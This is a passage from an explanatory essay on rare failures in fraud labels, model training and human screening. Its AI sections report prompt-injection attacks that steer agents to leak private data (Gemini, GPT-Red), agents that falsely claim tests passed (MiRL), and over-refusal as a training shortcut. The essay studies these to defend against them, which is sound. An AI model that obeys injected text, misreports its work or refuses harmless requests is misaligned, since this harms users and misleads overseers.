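Dhama developed a more elaborate correction for card payments. The network receives a payment's label only if the payment is approved, a report is made and the label arrives in time, so the chance of receiving the label is the product of three probabilities. If a payment has a 70 percent chance of approval, a 90 percent chance of then being reported and a 95 percent chance that its label then arrives in time, the product is about 0.6. The label's weight is the inverse of that, about 1.7.

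The estimator adds a model's predictions to these weights. In its simple form, it starts with the predicted probability of fraud, f, for every payment. If a label has arrived, it adds a correction:

estimate = f + (label − f) / q

The estimated fraud rate is the average over all payments. The corrections average zero if the predictions are right, whatever the weights, and they make up for errors in the predictions if the weights are right.

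The earlier example had 900,000 ordinary payments, 0.5 percent of them fraudulent, and 100,000 risky ones, of which 5.5 percent were fraudulent and 30 percent had labels. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 percent for every payment, or 5,000 frauds in total. Among the 30,000 labelled risky payments, it expects 150 frauds, but the labels show 1,650. Dividing the difference of 1,500 by 0.3 gives another 5,000 frauds, for a correct total of 10,000. The table shows what happens when other parts are wrong:

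| Predicted fraud rate, risky payments | Assumed propensity, risky payments | Estimated overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (wrong) | 0.3 (right) | 1% (right) |
| 5.5% (right) | 0.6 (wrong) | 1% (right) |
| 0.5% (wrong) | 0.6 (wrong) | 0.75% (wrong) |

The full version makes a separate correction at each stage. It uses three predictions: μ₀ before authorisation, μ₁ after approval and μ₂ after a report. With a, r and m as the propensities for approval, reporting and timely arrival, a payment's estimate is the sum of

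- μ₀
- (μ₁ − μ₀) / a, if the issuer approved the payment
- (μ₂ − μ₁) / (a × r), if there was also a report
- (label − μ₂) / (a × r × m), if the label also arrived in time

The middle terms matter when new information appears along the way, such as the result of an identity check. Otherwise the three predictions are the same, and the formula reduces to the simple form. Dhama proves that the estimate approaches the true fraud rate if, at each stage, either the propensity or the relevant predictions are right. A network might know how issuers approve payments and how long labels take, but know little about reporting. It could then rely on good predictions to correct for the reporting stage and on the propensities to correct for the other two.

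The proof also assumes that, given the recorded features, reporting does not depend on whether a payment was fraudulent. Dhama considers this roughly true where staffing and fixed thresholds determine what issuers report. But people seldom report legitimate payments as fraud, so a report is itself strong evidence of fraud. To use the method as described, the network would also need payments confirmed as legitimate, and the absence of a complaint is not confirmation. Nobody can test the result directly, because the true labels are missing. An estimate that changes when the network waits longer for labels is an indirect warning sign.

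Small propensities make the estimate unstable. If half of all payments have a propensity of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the average weight is 5.6, compared with 2 if every payment had a propensity of 0.5. The problem is worst for small issuers, whose propensities are themselves rough estimates. Dhama therefore uses shrinkage, which replaces an issuer's own estimate with a compromise between that estimate and the network average:

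λ × own estimate + (1 − λ) × network average

λ is close to 1 for an issuer with plenty of data and close to 0 for one with very little. In Dhama's example, a regional bank with 500 payments a month appears to report 15 percent of its frauds, which implies a weight of 6.7. The network average is 60 percent. With λ at one third, the compromise is 45 percent and the weight drops to 2.2. If the bank really does report only 15 percent, the weights now count only a third of its frauds, and the estimate depends on good predictions for the rest. Shrinkage therefore accepts some bias in return for stability. It can't help with a bank that never reports, because there are no labels to weight.

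### Why weights can fade in large networks

Developers also use weights in the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that the effect of these weights may fade as training continues. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and counted mistakes on one class up to 256 times as heavily as on the other. The weights strongly affected how many images the networks called dogs early in training, but there was no clear relationship after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different loss weights agreed on 82 percent of test images, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78 percent. A language model trained to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly.

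Weights matter when a model has to accept some errors and must choose which ones. A network that can fit every training example has no such choice to make. The usual loss still isn't zero for a correctly classified example. It is about exp(−m), where m is the margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the other's. Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives

w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

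A weight of 1,000 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 6.9. That reduction matters a lot when margins are around 2, but training keeps increasing them, and it is negligible next to a margin of 200. Earlier work had proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends only on where the examples lie.

Byrd and Lipton partly restored the effect of importance weighting with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps margins from growing without limit. But the effect of a given importance weight then depends on the strength of the regularisation, and it is unclear how to choose that strength. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not restore the effect.

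Later work has mostly upheld this result. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained it formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), they found that, with common loss functions, weighting does not change the model that training eventually reaches but can speed up learning on imbalanced data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced the fading effect in a small study.

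The gain in speed can be useful if training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the rare classes take longer to learn by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance. By that formula, with an imbalance of 10,000 to 1, like the assistant's, they would take about 100 times as long. In the model, weighting each class in proportion to one over the square root of its frequency removes most of the delay but doesn't change the end point.

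Another solution is to change the form of the loss. *Thumb on the Scale* cites work on the "vector scaling" loss, which can require a larger margin for the rare class. This loss rescales the margin instead of shifting it by a constant, so its effect does not disappear as margins grow.

Large language models often see each example only a few times, so weights may still have an effect when their training ends. But weights cannot correct the labels of unreported leaks. Suppose 20 requests of the same kind all led to leaks, and users reported one. A simple model has to treat all 20 alike, so with a weight of 20 the one report outweighs the 19 "harmless" labels. A network that can memorise each request can learn that one was harmful and 19 were safe, whatever the weight.

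## Can the rare errors be generated on purpose?

Importance weights only work on cases that somebody has already collected. Developers with five reported leaks can also create new test cases. They can invent a confidential file and an email from an impostor, give both to the assistant in a sandbox, and see whether it sends the file. This can help with both the rarity of leaks and the difficulty of detecting them. The developers decide how many dangerous requests the assistant receives, so a low base rate no longer limits the number of examples. They also know that the invented file must not leave the company, so they can recognise a leak that no user would have reported.

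### One system acts and another searches for its failures

Christiano's 2016 proposal for learning with catastrophes starts from an ideal version of this idea. Before each real episode, the developers would run the agent in every possible situation. Whenever they found a catastrophe, they would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. With a competent learning algorithm, this process provably ends. But a search through every situation takes exponential time, so Christiano replaced it with a second learner, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment:

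1. The adversary produces a situation and the agent acts in it.
2. A judge decides whether the resulting transcript is catastrophic.
3. If it is, the agent gets −1 and the adversary +1, both train on the result, and the count of safe transcripts returns to zero.
4. If it is not, the adversary gets −1 and tries again.
5. After N safe transcripts in a row, the agent handles one real episode.

The loop needs a judge that can recognise a catastrophe. If information leaks to a convincing impostor and the judge takes the impostor for a colleague, the adversary gets −1 for producing the leak, and training steers the adversary away from the leaks that the judge misses.

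Even with a perfect judge, N safe transcripts are weak evidence of safety on real requests. If the adversary fails 300 times in a row, the developers can be 95 percent confident that it succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. That bound applies only to the adversary they tested, and a better one might succeed immediately. Christiano hoped for an adversary so good that if it could not cause a catastrophe, the real environment could not either. He also saw serious problems with the approach and did not expect it to work on its own.

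### Keeping injuries out of stories

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the loop with people as the adversary. Their system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no character was injured. One language model, trained on fan fiction, wrote candidate sentences. A second, the classifier, scored each one for injury, and the system discarded those that scored too high. The researchers defined a catastrophe as an injury that the classifier let through.

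The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. The researchers then attacked it in three ways, retraining on the results each time:

- Contractors wrote stories by hand that contained an injury but got a low score.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these stories, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still accepted.
- Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

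These attacks added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples. For a fair comparison, the researchers removed the same number of ordinary excerpts each time. They then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a new failure:

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

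The training made a measurable difference only under attack, not on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 new excerpts from ordinary stories, 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed 2 of these, and the later versions missed 2 or 3. Even a perfect classifier would have caught only two more than the original, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

The low miss rate came largely from a very strict threshold. The filter rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2 percent, and so discarded about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the generator could write another sentence. The sharing assistant can't replace a refused request with another one. It loses 2 points for each needless refusal, one for the lost task and one as a penalty, so refusing a quarter of its roughly one million harmless requests would lose it about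 500,000 points, compared with 100,000 for all 100 leaks together.

Stories that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures had existed from the start and were not created by retraining. The failures also seemed milder, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten stories per classifier.

The doubled search times depend on who was searching. The contractors tended to find borderline cases, while the researchers used the same tool with different tactics and found more blatant injuries that the classifier still accepted. Recognising a failure was also harder than it sounds. Writers submitted a story only if they believed it contained an injury, but labellers marked only 46 percent of the handwritten training examples as injurious.

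### Sampling the outputs that training has made rare

The contractors looked for inputs that caused failures, while RePULSe, a method from Zhao and colleagues, searches for bad outputs to a given input. It kept reducing the probability of swear words in DistilGPT2 after ordinary policy gradients had almost stopped doing so.

RePULSe starts by defining a target distribution, which favours outputs with low rewards:

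target(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(−β × r(y))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. The factor π(y), the output's probability under the current policy, concentrates the target on bad outputs that the policy might produce. Without it, the target would contain mostly nonsense.

Suppose the assistant either completes a task, for a reward of 1, or leaks, for a reward of −1,000. With β = 0.01, the exponential multiplies the odds of a leak relative to a completed task by about 22,000. If the assistant leaks once in 10,000 requests, 69 percent of the outputs in the target are leaks.

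Sampling directly from the target is impractical because there are too many possible outputs to score. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second language model, the sampler, to imitate the target while the policy is learning. Their training objective penalises the sampler heavily for missing part of the target, because a sampler that produced only one kind of bad output would leave the policy untrained against the others. Importance weights correct for the remaining differences between the sampler and the target.

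The policy's update then has two parts:

ordinary policy gradient − α × average over the target of ∇log π(y)

The first part maintains the average reward. The second lowers the probability of whatever the target contains, with α setting its strength. In the ordinary gradient, the push on a leak shrinks in proportion to the leak's probability. In the simple softmax policy from earlier, the added push is α times the difference between the leak's share of the target and its share of the policy. With α = 1, the two pushes compare as follows:

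| Leak rate | Leaks in the target | Ordinary push on a leak | Added push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | −0.1 | −0.69 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | −0.001 | −0.022 |

The added push also fades eventually unless β rises, but it stays much larger than the ordinary one.

Each training step needs one set of samples from the policy and another from the sampler, which roughly doubles the computation. To keep comparisons fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the policy.

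RePULSe was also tested on two models larger than DistilGPT2, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, using 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke bad answers. At the same average performance, models trained with RePULSe generally produced fewer bad outputs than those trained with the alternatives, although for the 135-million-parameter model this was true only where bad outputs were already rare. The models trained with RePULSe also seemed to resist an automated attack better, but that test used only ten prompts.

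These experiments counted an output as bad if a reward model scored it below a threshold, and the same reward model had guided the training. Both the training and the test would have missed a harmful answer that scored well. For the assistant, a subtle leak that scores 1 would be no more common in the target than a completed task.

The advantage also depended on training for long enough. In settings where the policy was still improving quickly, RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods that had made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues add that a model with very few bad outputs at the start may give the sampler too little to learn from. This is a serious limitation for an assistant that leaks once in 10,000 requests. The method also doesn't generate prompts, so somebody still has to supply the impostor's email.

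### Restarting just before a known mistake

An agent may go wrong on a long task only after dozens of correct steps. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) avoid repeating those steps by starting each training run just before a known mistake. Their agents complete computing tasks by typing commands, and automated tests check the final result.

The researchers first collected the agent's mistakes on 2,017 tasks. One model flagged steps that seemed likely to cause failure and corrected them, so that the run could continue and later mistakes could be found. Another model sorted the 12,746 flagged steps into types. Eight types accounted for 52.1 percent of the steps, and the most common was false claims about tests, such as reporting that tests had passed without running them.

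To recreate the situation before a mistake, the researchers repeated the agent's earlier commands in a fresh copy of the computing environment. They kept a starting point only if every command gave exactly the same output as before. Only 219 of 640 passed.

The agent continued from each one to the end of the task. It received a reward only if it passed the task's tests and a judge model found that it had avoided the known mistake in its next five steps. The tests prevent an agent from earning the reward by doing nothing, and the judge prevents it from earning the reward by submitting unchecked work that happens to be right.

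The team trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, and measured four kinds of mistake from new starting points. On average, the mistake rates fell by 43 to 57 percent, depending on the judge. False claims about tests fell from 26.7 to 8.1 percent as measured by the judge used in training, and from 29.8 to 11.7 percent as measured by a different judge. Because both judges found a drop, the model had probably learned more than how to satisfy one of them. A comparison model trained only on test results still made false claims about tests 22.5 percent of the time, as measured by the first judge, and printed binary files as text about five times as often as before training.

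The agent also became more capable. It scored 51.8 percent on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 47.4 percent for the comparison model, and used 35 percent as many training runs. The two scored about the same on a harder benchmark. Training on the tasks where the mistakes occurred, by itself, lowered the Lite score from 43.4 to 37.4 percent. Restarting before the mistakes added 7.9 points, and the judge's condition added another 6.5, bringing the score to 51.8 percent.

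Restarting the assistant just before an earlier leak could help because it may be more likely to repeat a mistake in the same situation than to leak on an ordinary request. Suppose it leaks in 25 percent of these restarts. About 90 percent of groups of eight runs would then contain both leaks and safe actions, which GRPO could compare. With ordinary requests, only one group in 1,250 would contain a leak, so GRPO could rarely make this comparison even if every leak were visible.

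But the developers need a known leak to restart from, and user reports would give them only five. MiRL's mistakes were also far from rare, since each of the eight types appeared in at least 6.9 percent of the tasks. The other half of the mistakes, many of them specific to a single task, received no targeted training. Tian and colleagues trained one base model once with each method, so another training run may give different results.

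### Teaching a model what to disclose

Several groups have generated cases to train models not to leak data. Many of them rely on contextual integrity, the theory that whether a disclosure violates privacy depends on who is sending what to whom, about whom, and on what terms. For example, an assistant that books a medical appointment should give the patient's name and referral, but not the full details of their insurance.

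Lan, Inan and Abdelnabi (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to make this distinction. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation that includes the work, describes the method in full. GPT-4 wrote about 700 cases in areas such as healthcare, finance and family life. Each contained a task, some information that the task required and some that the model should withhold. The two kinds appeared together without labels. The reward was

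share of required items disclosed − share of restricted items disclosed

An answer in the wrong format scored −1. Because the researchers had marked keywords for every item, a program could calculate the reward without a human judge, although it might miss a paraphrase of a restricted item. Disclosing everything scored 1 − 1 = 0 and disclosing nothing also scored 0, so the model could not do well by always sharing or always refusing.

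On 73 held-out cases, training the language model Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of its answers that disclosed no restricted information from 46.9 to 75.0 percent, and the share that included everything required from 62.5 to 67.2 percent. After training, a quarter of the answers still disclosed restricted information. The rate would probably be much lower in ordinary use, because every test case contained a temptation to disclose it.

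A harder test is whether the training carries over to cases from another source. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives results on PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark in which agents use tools such as email. The "prompt" columns show results for models that received only an instruction to consider whether each item was appropriate to share. Helpfulness runs from 0 to 3.

| Model | Leak rate: original | Prompt | RL | Helpfulness: original | Prompt | RL |
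|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

RL reduced leaks in three of the four models with little effect on helpfulness. The prompt alone reduced Mistral's leaks more than RL did, but also made it much less helpful. Llama's overall leak rate did not improve, perhaps because it gave so few helpful answers before RL. The share of its helpful answers that leaked fell from 38.9 to 29.4 percent.

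Fixed test cases may understate how often errors occur. Microsoft converted PrivacyLens, a set of fixed test cases, into live tasks in which agents operated real tools. When OpenAI's o3 model was given a general instruction to protect privacy, its leak rate rose from 17.4 percent in the fixed version to 24.3 percent in the live one. A separate prompt that made the model identify and assess each flow of information kept the rate at about 7 percent in both versions.

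Other researchers have since extended the training to more complicated agents. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, trained groups of cooperating agents on privacy preferences and report up to 12.32 percent less leakage with similar helpfulness. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) uses failed runs to train a small second model that advises an agent at each step. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) rewards research agents, whose search queries can reveal private information, for both privacy and task performance. One run could involve more than 30 calls to the model, which made training unstable with a single reward at the end, so the researchers rewarded each stage separately.

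Low leak rates in short tests can still be misleading. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a study in which GPT-5's privacy violation rate rose from 0.1 percent with one task to 9.6 percent with 40. When the researchers ran the same prompts five times, the rate reached 25.1 percent, because the model disclosed different details each time. Instructions to protect privacy tended to make models share either everything or nothing.

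### Training against injected instructions

An attack can also cause a leak. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an assistant will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the assistant will follow them. The aim is often to extract private data. AI companies now generate such attacks in large numbers and train their models to ignore them.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google's researchers placed made-up private data, such as a passport number, in artificial conversations so that they could count disclosures without endangering anyone. Gemini 2.0 often sent out the private data, whereas Gemini 2.5, which had been trained on prompt injection attacks, recognised the attempt and warned the user. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report cautions that a low attack success rate doesn't always mean a model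 is secure. A smaller model had resisted some attacks better than a larger one, probably because it was less capable.

During reinforcement learning, Anthropic rewards Claude for identifying and refusing instructions injected into simulated web pages. In its account of Claude Opus 4.5, the company calls a 1 percent attack success rate a significant improvement but still a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

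In December 2025, OpenAI described a language model it had trained with RL to attack its browser agent. The company then trained new versions of the agent against this attacker, prioritizing attacks "where the target agents currently fail", according to a statement quoted by ITPro. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be completely solved.

OpenAI later applied Christiano's basic loop on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and several defenders together, using about as much computation as the RL training of the company's recent models. In each round, the attacker could change one piece of untrusted content, such as a search result, and test versions on a defender before submitting one. It earned a reward if its final attack worked and followed the rules, which included not changing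 the user's instructions. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task.

The attacker often settled on a narrow kind of attack when it trained against only one defender. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. The trained attacker succeeded in more scenarios than human attackers had in an earlier competition. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of kinds of attack it would not produce.

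OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half, along with some entire types of task, for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted about 50 to 89 percent of these held-out attacks. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the competition's scenarios, less than 4 percent succeeded. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of attacks in one difficult class and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent, although the two models differ in more than this training.

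The attackers also exploited weaknesses in the judge. In one exercise, a defender was told not to use special symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A defender that trains on many such cases could learn to refuse harmless requests.

Over-refusal is a known shortcut in this kind of training. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset designed partly to avoid it. The dataset teaches models which instructions take priority when those of the developer, the user and outside content conflict. After GPT-5-Mini was trained on it, with new attacks generated during training, the model's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. On general safety tests, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent while helpfulness improved. Over-refusal is therefore avoidable,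 at least on the requests in these benchmarks.

### Synthetic frauds

Fraud researchers began generating rare cases long before language models could write them. A standard method is the synthetic minority over-sampling technique (SMOTE), which creates a new fraud on the line between two known ones:

new fraud = first fraud + α × (second fraud − first fraud)

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1. If one fraud was for €100 at 2 a.m. and another for €500 at 4 a.m., the midpoint is a fraud for €300 at 3 a.m. *Fraud is Not Just Rarity* (2025) calls SMOTE a strong baseline, but notes that its points may be too similar to the originals and may fall between separate clusters of fraud.

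A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a more flexible alternative to SMOTE. One network generates synthetic examples of fraud while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection through Transformer-Enhanced GAN Oversampling* (2025) argues that SMOTE cannot capture the complexity of financial data because it interpolates along straight lines between existing examples, and cites work in which GAN-generated examples improved detection.

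A more complex method does not always produce more realistic data. *Q-SYNTH* (2026) compared SMOTE, an ordinary GAN and a hybrid with a quantum component. SMOTE matched the distributions of individual features, such as payment amounts, most closely, and the ordinary GAN was much further from the real data. The study also trained a simple classifier to tell real frauds from synthetic ones. Its AUC was 0.519 for SMOTE, 0.512 for the GAN and 0.475 for the hybrid, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The classifier was probably too simple to be a demanding test, since it could not detect the GAN's frauds even though their distributions were visibly different from those of real frauds.

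Realism is also not enough, because all three generators learn from labelled frauds and reproduce the gaps in the labels. In the earlier example with 8 blatant and 92 subtle leaks, users reported about four of the blatant ones and one of the subtle ones. If a generator imitated those reports, about 80 percent of its leaks would be blatant, compared with 8 percent of real leaks. Generating thousands of cases would add no information about the unreported leaks.

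### Gaps in coverage and distorted base rates

An adversary that invents its own attacks can go beyond the reported cases, but its methods and its judge limit how far. Suppose it can reproduce all the blatant kinds of leak and half of the subtle ones, and the judge recognises 60 percent of the subtle leaks it sees. Training then covers 8 + 92 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 36 of the 100 leaks. Even if training eliminated all of these, the assistant would still leak about 64 times in a million requests, although the adversary might no longer find any failures.

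Success against the adversary therefore does not show the leak rate in ordinary use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated attacks in general. Because these attacks concentrate on prompts that cause failures, they show where and how a model fails but not how probable those failures are. Similarly, doubling the time Redwood's contractors needed to find an injury did not mean that injuries in ordinary stories had become half as common.

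Like rebalancing, training on generated cases changes the base rate that a model learns. Suppose one in 10,000 requests would normally lead to a leak, but the developers generate enough attacks that half of the assistant's training requests would. The odds of harm in training are then about 10,000 times higher. If the penalty for a leak stays at 1,000, the assistant learns to refuse any request with a true risk above about one in 10 million, when the correct threshold is about one in 1,000. To restore that threshold, the developers would have to reduce the penalty for a generated leak to about 0.1.

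The distortion matters only for requests that the assistant cannot classify with certainty, such as one from an unfamiliar address that may belong to an impostor or a new colleague. If developers add harmless requests that closely resemble the attacks and reward the assistant for completing them, it has a reason to look for what really distinguishes the two. The developers must still choose a realistic mix or correct for an unrealistic one, which requires an estimate of how common real leaks are.

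## Do planted cases help people who screen for rare targets?

Planting cases for human screeners is similar to training a model on generated cases. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of travellers' bags, and a hospital can add scans showing known cancers to those its radiologists read. These planted cases can test the screeners, and may also counteract the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

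Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated the low prevalence effect in 2005 with simulated baggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Mammography may have the same problem, because any one sign of cancer can be about ten times rarer than cancer itself.

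### A higher threshold and a shorter search

Suppose that every image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target, and that the observer says "present" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Misses can then rise because images with and without targets have become harder to tell apart, or because the observer demands more evidence. Only a higher threshold also reduces false alarms, the psychologists' term for false positives. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of image, the error rates reveal both quantities:

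discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of targets the observer finds. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Psychologists write discrimination as d′, which is unrelated to the detection probability d.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, gradually changed how often targets appeared. People's threshold for calling an item a target and the time they took to answer "absent" both followed the change, with some delay, while their ability to tell targets from other items stayed about the same. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity affects two decisions: how much evidence to demand and how long to search before giving up.

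People may set a higher threshold because they try to make about as many misses as false alarms, an explanation proposed in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012). With 10 targets in 1,000 images, 3 misses would balance 3 false alarms, but the miss rate would be 30 percent and the false alarm rate only 0.3 percent. Balancing the two counts is reasonable if both errors are equally harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold that minimizes total harm is far lower.

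Some misses in laboratory searches are just hasty answers. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and can often correct their misses when given the chance. But Chen and Howe (2016) point out in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that in harder searches, a chance to correct answers did not remove the tendency to miss rare targets more often.

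### Cancers slipped into a hospital's work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists during their normal work. They gave 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without fictitious names and records, and slipped them into a hospital's screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. Each planted case went to one of fourteen radiologists. Nine months later, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours.

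| | Normal work, about 1% cancers | Single session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 14 | 6 |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Threshold | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows come from applying the formulas to the error rates. They suggest that the radiologists lowered their threshold and also told the cases apart better. If they had lowered their threshold by the same amount without telling the cases apart any better, misses would have fallen to about 17 percent and false alarms would have risen to about 34 percent. How much each change contributed is uncertain, because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

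The radiologists missed 15 cancers in their normal work. In the session, all six readers found 7 of these, and at least one reader found each of the other 8, so most of the missed cancers were visible. The 30 percent is not the hospital's usual miss rate, because the researchers chose cases of varying difficulty, including some earlier scans on which a radiologist had overlooked the cancer.

The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that these conditions should have made them less careful, if anything, which makes rarity the more likely cause of the extra misses.

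Among 10,000 women, 30 of whom have cancer, readers with the session's error rates would find about 5 more cancers than readers with the clinic's rates, but would also recall about 700 more healthy women.

### How feedback raises the threshold

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches with targets in 1 to 30 percent of the images to searches with targets in 40 to 60 percent. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was 1.80 standard deviations higher on average, but their ability to tell images with targets from those without did not reliably change.

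The shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger with feedback after every image than with no feedback. This difference is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86. If the overall average of 1.80 lies between the averages of the two groups, the shift was between about 0.8 and 1.8 without feedback and about 1.8 and 2.8 with it. The overall average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

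Feedback probably has this effect because, when targets are rare, nearly all of it confirms that "absent" was the right answer. Without feedback, people may suspect they are overlooking targets. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, lowered the share of images with a target from 80 to 20 percent. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets at the lower rate. The 98 who received none did not reliably miss more, but raised more false alarms.

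Laboratory feedback also reveals every miss, which real feedback seldom does. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, notes that airport screeners may find out whether they were right about a suspect bag because somebody opens it, but they probably get no feedback when they miss a weapon. This could further raise their threshold for flagging a bag, since nearly every correction they receive would be about a needless search.

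### Bursts and probes

In a 2007 experiment that Chen and Howe describe, Wolfe's group showed people 1,000 baggage images, 2 percent of them with targets, and gave no feedback. They also inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of them with targets, and gave feedback only on the bursts. The bursts removed the extra misses on the ordinary images because people became more willing to say "present". False alarms rose, and discrimination stayed about the same.

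Two later studies, one of cytologists screening for cervical cancer and one of newly trained baggage screeners, found that bursts also improved discrimination. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that in the baggage study, the fourth of five sets of bags contained many weapons, and the better detection carried over to the fifth.

It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. Chen and Howe cite evidence that it fades within a few dozen images. But in Wolfe's study, where 803 people judged pictures of skin lesions in sets of 80, feedback in one set shifted their threshold throughout the next. A longer break between the sets made no significant difference. Sets without feedback had no clear influence on the sets that followed, and discrimination barely changed in any condition.

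In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the planted images through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 "probe" images, all with a T and followed by feedback, helped them find more Ts in the ordinary images. Showing the extra images in one burst, with a T in half of them, worked about as well.

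False alarms did not rise, but they were so rare that this is weak evidence of better discrimination. In the last experiment, probes increased the hit rate from 68.7 to 74.4 percent. A lower threshold alone could produce that gain, and it would raise a false alarm rate of 1 percent to only about 1.5 percent.

Eye movements provide better evidence. With probes, the share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8 to 12.5 percent. They inspected about as many items as before and were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it. The probes had drawn their eyes towards shapes like the probed letter, so they searched more effectively rather than just saying "present" more often.

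When people had to look for both T and O but every probe contained the same letter, that benefit did not extend to the other letter. Baggage screeners may therefore need probes that resemble each kind of weapon. Airports already have a system for showing probes, called threat image projection, which tells screeners when the weapon they have spotted is artificial. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than those without it, but the performance data are classified.

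### False feedback, rewards and catch trials

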